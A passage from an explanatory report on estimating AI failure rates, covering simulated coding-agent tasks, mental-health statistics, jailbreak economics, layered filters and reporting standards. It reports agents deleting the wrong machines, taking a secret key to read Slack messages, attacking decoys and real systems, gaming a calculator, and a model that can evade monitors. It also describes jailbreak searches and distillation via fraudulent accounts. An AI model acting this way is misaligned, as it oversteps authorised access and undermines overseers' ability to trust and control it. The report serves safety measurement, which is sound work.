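Outside researchers can't repeat these measurements because only OpenAI has the conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum used for their toxic prompts. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they replayed recent private conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

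Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Even on these old conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking, which first appeared in that model, at a rate similar to that in real use.

For six categories closely tied to agentic work, however, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. An outsider can use it to get a rough idea of ordinary chat failures, but not of what an agent does over a long task.

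The comparison also depends on OpenAI's own measurements, because there is no independent record of the real rates. If its judge overlooks a fault in both the public and the private conversations, the two estimates will agree but both will be wrong.

### What coding agents do on real tasks

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the agent may run commands that change files or contact other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the developer is trying to predict. OpenAI instead has another model imitate the tools. That model has access to a copy of the code from that time and to records of past tool responses.

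Williams and colleagues tested how realistic the simulation was on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. They showed a judge the real run and the simulated one and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI grades misbehaviour by coding agents from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that it would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5. The company reports that it then found increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use. In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, chose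 three others without asking, and stopped the processes running on them. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost.

GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol. OpenAI gave both models the same 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees. The monitor flagged Sol for severity 3 on 73 tasks, or about one in 740, and Astra on 34, or about one in 1,600. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. In one of the 34 cases, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

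Astra's greater awareness of being tested could have made it look better in this comparison. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had mentioned that it might be in a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags, compared with 53% fewer on the full set. Test awareness is therefore a less likely explanation for the difference, although a model could suspect a test without writing it down.

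Flags for minor faults were far more common. Astra received a severity-1 or severity-2 flag on 13.6% of the tasks and Sol on 19.5%. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, even though its overall rate was lower.

OpenAI also monitors its employees' coding agents as they work. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that in about five months the monitoring system reviewed tens of millions of runs and raised moderate-severity alerts on about 1,000 conversations, many of them from staff deliberately testing it. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 runs, far below the severity-3 rates in the simulations. But the models, monitors and severity scales differ, so the figures don't show that real use is safer than the simulations suggest.

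### Distress that users bring to the model

Some of the most widely quoted figures from real use describe the users rather than the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of a mental-health crisis or of strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The next table sets those estimates beside the failures that Williams and colleagues later measured for GPT-5.4: reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, giving unsafe help with self-harm, and encouraging harmful dependence.

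| Concern | Weekly users showing signs | Messages showing signs, per 100,000 | GPT-5.4's failures, per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 10 | 5.2 |
| Suicidal thoughts or planning | 0.15% | 50 | 3.7 |
| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 30 | 32.1 |

The last two columns come from different months, models and definitions, so dividing the last by the one before it doesn't show how often a person in distress gets a bad answer. A model can also encourage dependence in reply to a message that shows no sign of attachment. In the bottom row, the division would give more than 100%.

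OpenAI's post gives percentages of users but not the number of people they represent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplied the percentages by roughly 800 million weekly users, a total that Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* attributes to OpenAI's chief executive. That gives about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. The multiplication is reasonable because the percentages and the total both refer to weekly users at about the same time.

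The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would not give a yearly total, since the same person may show signs in many weeks. More importantly, these are estimates of how many people in distress use ChatGPT. Many of them would have been in distress anyway, and the figures don't show how many people ChatGPT helped or made worse.

The estimates are also uncertain because the signs are so rare. Suppose 1 in 10,000 messages shows signs of psychosis, and a detection program catches all of these but wrongly flags another 1 in 10,000. Half of its flags are then wrong, even though it judges 99.99% of messages correctly. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported numbers.

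In the same post, OpenAI estimates that an update in October 2025 reduced model answers that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in conversations about severe mental-health symptoms or suicide, and by about 80% in conversations where users showed emotional reliance. The post doesn't give the rate before the update, so readers can't work out how many people still received a poor answer.

OpenAI also tested the updated model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, and 92% of its answers met the guidelines, up from 27%. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to elicit poor answers, so the remaining 8% isn't a failure rate for ordinary users. Clinicians who rated the same answers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

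### Failures that the records miss

A count of known faults leaves out any that nobody has thought to look for, so Williams and colleagues also had an automated program search the simulated conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking was the only new kind they knew of in the period they studied. The program would have found it before the release of GPT-5.1, but they established this afterwards, and the fault was fairly common.

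The same kind of search through about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found nothing new. The researchers calculate that this rules out only faults that occur in more than about one answer in 35,000. Their calculation assumes that the search program never misses a fault that appears at least ten times, which nobody has shown.

Many of the honesty categories also depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. A judge can tell that a model knowingly stated something false only if the model wrote that it knew the statement was false. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. So a falling rate in these categories could mean that the model has become more honest or that the judge can detect less of its dishonesty.

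The ChatGPT figures also leave out much of the traffic. Williams and colleagues excluded people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, along with temporary chats, business accounts, OpenAI's own staff, conversations with attached files, and all use through other companies' software. Someone planning to misuse the model has a reason to prefer a temporary chat. OpenAI doesn't publish a message count for the remaining traffic, so multiplying these rates by ChatGPT's total daily messages would give a number with no clear meaning.

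The judge also assesses only one answer from each conversation, so it may miss harm that builds up over weeks, such as growing dependence, if each answer looks acceptable on its own. The researchers tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this didn't noticeably improve their estimates for the faults they were counting.

Ordinary traffic is also a poor guide to behaviour under unusual pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol received severity-3 flags on only 0.135% of employees' coding tasks. But when OpenAI gave it exceptionally difficult hacking problems without the usual safeguards, it made substantial attacks on planted decoys that it should have left alone in 55.4% of runs. Astra attacked none of the decoys. OpenAI designed this test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on similar problems. A simulation based on everyday coding would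 have contained few such situations.

Finally, some failures are too rare to appear reliably in a simulation. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance of seeing it in a simulation of one million is about 9.5%. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The researchers suggest choosing more of the risky conversations and correcting for that choice afterwards, as in importance sampling. This can't help with a failure that arises only from a new ability that no past conversation called on.

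OpenAI's highest severity level is for misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan, and neither Astra nor Sol received a flag at that level in the 54,218 simulated tasks. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one in 18,000. Monitoring of tens of millions of real runs also produced no alert at its highest level, which would lower the limit to below one in three million. This lower limit holds only if the monitor would have detected such a plan and if future models and tasks resemble those already monitored.

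## When does a single failure matter, and what can lower the odds?

Most language model mistakes do limited, repairable damage. If a chatbot gives a wrong date, the user loses some time, and the developer can collect such mistakes and train the next version to make fewer. The right way to measure this kind of harm is to multiply the expected number of failures by the average damage per failure. Jones and colleagues are more concerned about cases where one failure could be catastrophic.

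### Harms that a developer can correct

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes this distinction for any AI system. He defines a setting as low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only the system's average behaviour matters over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. He calls the rest of the problem "handling catastrophes" and admits that he doesn't know how to state it precisely.

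Christiano's formal version uses the most damage a single decision can do (ρ), the number of decisions made before the developer can retrain on the results (k), and the total number of decisions (T). The goal is to keep the total damage, compared with a well-behaved system, within a constant multiple of ρk√T. With a hundred times as many decisions, this limit rises only tenfold, rather than the hundredfold expected at a fixed failure rate, because retraining keeps lowering the rate. Christiano can prove such a limit only for learning problems simpler than training a neural network, and only if the training objective scores decisions correctly.

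The limit is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Suppose a service has 3,000 failures a day. Nearly all of them cost $50, but one in a million causes $10 billion of damage. These rare disasters add $10,000 to the average cost of a failure, 200 times the ordinary damage. Yet a disaster would happen only about once every 11 months, so anyone estimating the average from a week without one would get $50.

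The expected number of failures can be the right measure even when the harm is irreversible. Nobody can undo a death to which a bad answer contributed, but a tenfold cut in such answers would prevent about nine in ten of these deaths. The probability of at least one failure becomes the right measure when a single event, such as an engineered pandemic, would do so much harm that no later improvement could make up for it.

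Low-stakes decisions aren't automatically safe either, because people can correct only the failures they recognise. Christiano describes a world in which every big change takes thousands of small steps, and things get steadily worse because people can't understand what each step does.

### A budget for catastrophic failures

Suppose a developer will accept a 1% chance of any catastrophic failure in a trillion queries, which is about 11 months of ChatGPT messages at three billion a day. Then np can be at most about 0.01, which limits p to about 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 100 trillion. By the rule of three, confirming this directly would take 300 trillion answers without a failure, or about 270 years of ChatGPT traffic.

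Whatever the deployment's size, direct evidence for a 1% limit takes about 300 times as many queries as the product will serve. If the product will serve n queries, the failure rate per query, p, can be at most 0.01/n, and testing for that rate takes 3/p answers, or 300n. Importance sampling doesn't solve this problem, since researchers have checked it only down to rates of about one in a billion, and mostly for single tokens.

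A developer can instead break the probability of a catastrophe into factors. Suppose that one query in a million is a serious request for help with mass harm, and that one harmful answer in 10,000 would lead to a catastrophe. The model could then fail on one such request in 10,000 and stay within the budget, because 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹⁴. Confirming that failure rate takes only 30,000 answers without a failure. But the case for safety depends just as much on the other two factors, and testing the model can't show how often a harmful answer leads to a catastrophe.

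### Why a harmful answer may not lead to disaster

The usual objections to the alarming arithmetic are reasons to think that one of these factors is small. The simplest is that a harmful answer is only text. To build a weapon, a person must also find materials, do practical work and avoid attention. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that a novice can cause large-scale harm only after more than two weeks of effort.

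This objection is strong for weapons but weak for agents, because an agent's output can itself be the harmful act. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) points out that an agent with the right tools can delete a company's live database in a single call.

A serious project may also need many correct answers. Suppose it needs 20, and each attempt at a question produces a correct answer 1% of the time. An attacker who can recognise a correct answer will collect all 20 in about 2,000 attempts. An attacker who can check only the finished result has a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of getting each full set right, and no feasible amount of repetition will help. Most real attackers are somewhere in between, because they can test some steps, but testing takes time and materials.

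Jailbreaks can also make a model less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's account of the filters it builds for its Claude models, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, but only 49% and 32.3% under two jailbreaks. If each answer were independent, the chance of eight correct answers in a row would fall from 9% to 0.3% and 0.01%. Cunningham and colleagues are not very reassured by this, because the two jailbreaks differed so much that attackers can probably find others that reduce accuracy less.

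The strongest reply is that successes are not independent. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a field, so an attacker who finds one doesn't have to start again for each answer. The need for many correct answers therefore protects best against novices in chemistry and biology who have no universal jailbreak. It protects less against experts, who can spot a mistake, and least against hackers, who can run a program and see whether it works.

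Persistence can also expose an attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. They collected more than 16 million answers, or fewer than 700 per account on average. The pattern became visible because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. Anthropic discovered the largest campaign while it was still running, but that campaign reached over 13 million exchanges.

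A jailbreaker might be easier to catch, because a request for a weapon is suspicious on its own, while many of those prompts looked harmless one at a time. But a jailbreaker may need only thousands of attempts, which could be harder to notice. The developer can't detect misuse when people run an open model on their own computers, and detection is difficult when an attacker sends one malicious email to each of a thousand victims. Catching attackers also doesn't prevent accidental failures.

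Early failures can prompt repairs before a worse one happens. Suppose a fault causes ten minor incidents a month and one disaster every 100 months on average. The first minor incident will come after about three days. If the repair then takes a month, the chance of a disaster before the repair is finished is about 1.1%. Nearly all of that risk falls during the repair, so faster repairs would help more than faster detection. This works only if the minor incidents have the same cause as the disaster and somebody takes them seriously.

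Clymer and colleagues also assume a repair time of one month. In their example simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards, and the estimated risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit, because misuse projects take time. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

A repair may also fix only the place where the failure occurred. In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) disclosed that agents in a routine hacking test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. On October 1, it described security changes to its tests. Three days earlier, it had reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. A more secure test environment contains such behaviour but doesn't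 make a model less likely to attempt it.

### Fewer failures per attempt, or fewer attempts

Safety training usually makes harmful answers rarer without making them impossible. When p is small, (1 − p/10)^(10N) is almost the same as (1 − p)^N, so if training cuts every elicitation probability tenfold, an attacker can still reach the same chance of success with about ten times as many attempts. In the Beta(0.3, 30) example, this cut would lower the success rate after 10,000 attempts from 82.6% to about 65.5%, which was the rate after 1,000 attempts before the cut. Ordinary users would see 90% fewer failures.

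Making ten times as many attempts can be cheap, as the costs in the experiment by Hughes and colleagues showed. But a defence that makes some requests immune puts a limit on the success rate that more attempts can't raise.

Limiting the number of attempts is as effective as lowering the elicitation probability p, as long as the limit holds. If p is one in 100,000 and the operator bans an account after ten attempts, an attacker with one account has a 0.01% chance of success. An attacker with 20,000 accounts has an 86% chance. Having that many accounts is realistic, because Anthropic found a single reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced the ones Anthropic banned.

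Identity checks make each replacement account harder to get. If every new account took two hours of work, 20,000 of them would take one person about 20 working years. Clymer and colleagues also measure the effect of bans in time. Their hypothetical developer tells the testers who look for jailbreaks when they would have lost their accounts, and adds a penalty to their recorded time. It doesn't actually ban them, because constant bans would disrupt the search. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks.

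The next step is to estimate how many people would give up. If a set of requests takes time t on an unprotected model, and evading the safeguards adds time E, someone using the protected model needs t + E to have the same chance of success. Suppose ten people a year attempt a project that has a 10% chance of success after 30 days of work, and 20% of them would persist that long. The expected number of successes is 0.2 a year. If the safeguards add 60 days and only 2% would persist for 90, the expected number falls to 0.02 a year. The safeguards cut the risk tenfold, even though a patient attacker can still defeat them.

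Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that these inputs are mostly expert guesses. They also say the approach is hard to justify for harms that need only a few requests, since a few successful evasions may take an attacker very little time.

### What tests of deployed filters found

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack a series of filter systems. Each tester looked for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got it to answer more than five of the eight in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

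| Filter system | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One filter that reads each answer together with its question | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| A cheap filter followed by a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.0 |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. In addition, the systems protected different Claude models, and the questions and payments changed partway through the series.

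The figure of one vulnerability in 198,000 queries measures how much searching it took to find a method, which the finder could then reuse or share, so it is also not an elicitation probability. The search took 30 hours. No tester found an attack that got the production system to answer all eight questions in the required detail.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, but every system they tested remained vulnerable. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which could reduce the human effort that made those searches slow.

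Filters also raise false alarms, which add up just as failures do. The production system flagged 0.05% of real queries in a month-long trial, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. At ChatGPT's volume, 0.05% would be 1.5 million queries a day, most of them presumably harmless.

### Filters that miss the same requests

If two filters miss shares p₁ and p₂ of dangerous requests, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that both miss as

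p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two filters' misses, not Christiano's maximum cost. When misses are rare, even a weak correlation makes it much more likely that both filters miss the same request. If each filter misses one request in 1,000, a correlation of 0.1 means both miss about one in 10,000, so adding the second filter cuts the failure rate only tenfold instead of a thousandfold.

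Yang measured how often different safety checks miss the same actions, using 1,119 examples of agent actions, 560 of which a safe system should block. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of those 560. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but both missed it in 5.2%, a correlation of 0.43. Fixed rules that look for certain patterns in the text missed 13.4%. The rules and one of the judges both missed the same action in 1.3% of cases, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

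A filter's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much it will add to other filters. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set missed a fifth fewer dangerous actions, but the new rules caught none of the actions that any group of three judges had missed. The data can't show how much of the overlap in the judges' misses comes from shared blind spots and how much from cases that are hard for any judge.

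Nobody tried to evade the filters in Yang's tests. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a collection from a less familiar field.

Alotaibi and Ahmed did use attackers that adapted to each defence, and tested seven safeguards, mainly around a small open model. The attacks tended to get the same harmful requests past different safeguards, but this overlap was not clearly greater for any pair of safeguards than between two runs of the same attack with no safeguard. Much of the overlap arose because some requests were more likely than others to succeed against the unprotected model. A separate AI filter worked best by far, cutting attack success from 74% to 3%, but a different kind of attack with a thirtieth of the budget got past it 19% of the time. In every comparison precise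 enough to tell, the complete set of safeguards let through more attacks than expected from measuring each one separately. A developer should therefore test attacks against the whole system instead of multiplying the success rates measured for each safeguard.

Cunningham and colleagues found a more promising combination, which pairs a separate filter with a monitor that reads the protected model's internal activity. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the monitor's errors were less correlated with the filter's than two separate filters' errors were with each other. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, a simpler monitor of this kind was good at telling ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones, but it blocked none of the prompts that the attack had adapted to it. The monitor and filter may therefore fail together more often when someone attacks the combination than they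 did on the recorded attacks. The production system's results are better evidence, because its testers faced the monitor and the filter together.

### What to report beside a failure rate

A single failure rate leaves out most of what a reader needs to estimate the risk. The table shows what a fuller report might contain for a hypothetical model.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Query population | Requests for help with dangerous chemicals, written by specialists |
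| Number of attempts | One attempt at each of 30,000 requests, and 1,000 attempts at each of 300 others |
| Judge | A named program that catches 90% of harmful answers, with people checking every flag |
| Result and confidence bound | Single attempts: no failures, so at most one in 9,000 with 95% confidence. Repeated attempts: 12 of 300 requests failed, or 4% (95% interval about 2% to 7%) |
| Severity | Incomplete instructions that a specialist could finish |
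| Expected volume | 5,000 such requests a month, so at most about 0.6 failures a month from single attempts |

The 0% and the 4% would seem to contradict each other if readers didn't know the number of attempts. Readers also need the volume to convert the limit of one in 9,000 into a number of failures.

Researchers already recommend most of these items. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends that testers define success, describe the test set, identify the judge, check it against independent labels, report severity separately and show how success rises with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues argue that success after many attempts represents the real risk better than success after one, and their method can give a confidence interval for a forecast.

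Official guidance covers the items less evenly. UK AISI has published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse, with a template of specific questions for developers. Its later summary of the work by Clymer and colleagues, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, addresses how much measured protection should be enough for a given level of risk. Both documents make recommendations that are not legally binding.

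In the United States, the standards agency NIST drafted voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes analysis and reporting as one of the draft's three stages. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". NIST's companion report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, deals more directly with confidence bounds and warns that common ways of reporting results may misstate their uncertainty or confuse different kinds of performance.

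Guidance on ordinary benchmarks doesn't necessarily apply to persistent attackers. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, excludes both adversarial testing of safeguards and the interpretation of results from its best-practice document for evaluations.

The European Union's code of practice comes closest to calling for an estimate of the whole risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, but developers of the most advanced models can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against them since August 2, 2026. The safety chapter in *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) recognises the importance of continuously assessing whether safeguards work. Signatories also commit to estimating the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk,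 according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The likelihood of a harm depends partly on how many people use the model and how often attackers can try, so a developer can't estimate it without assuming a figure for both.
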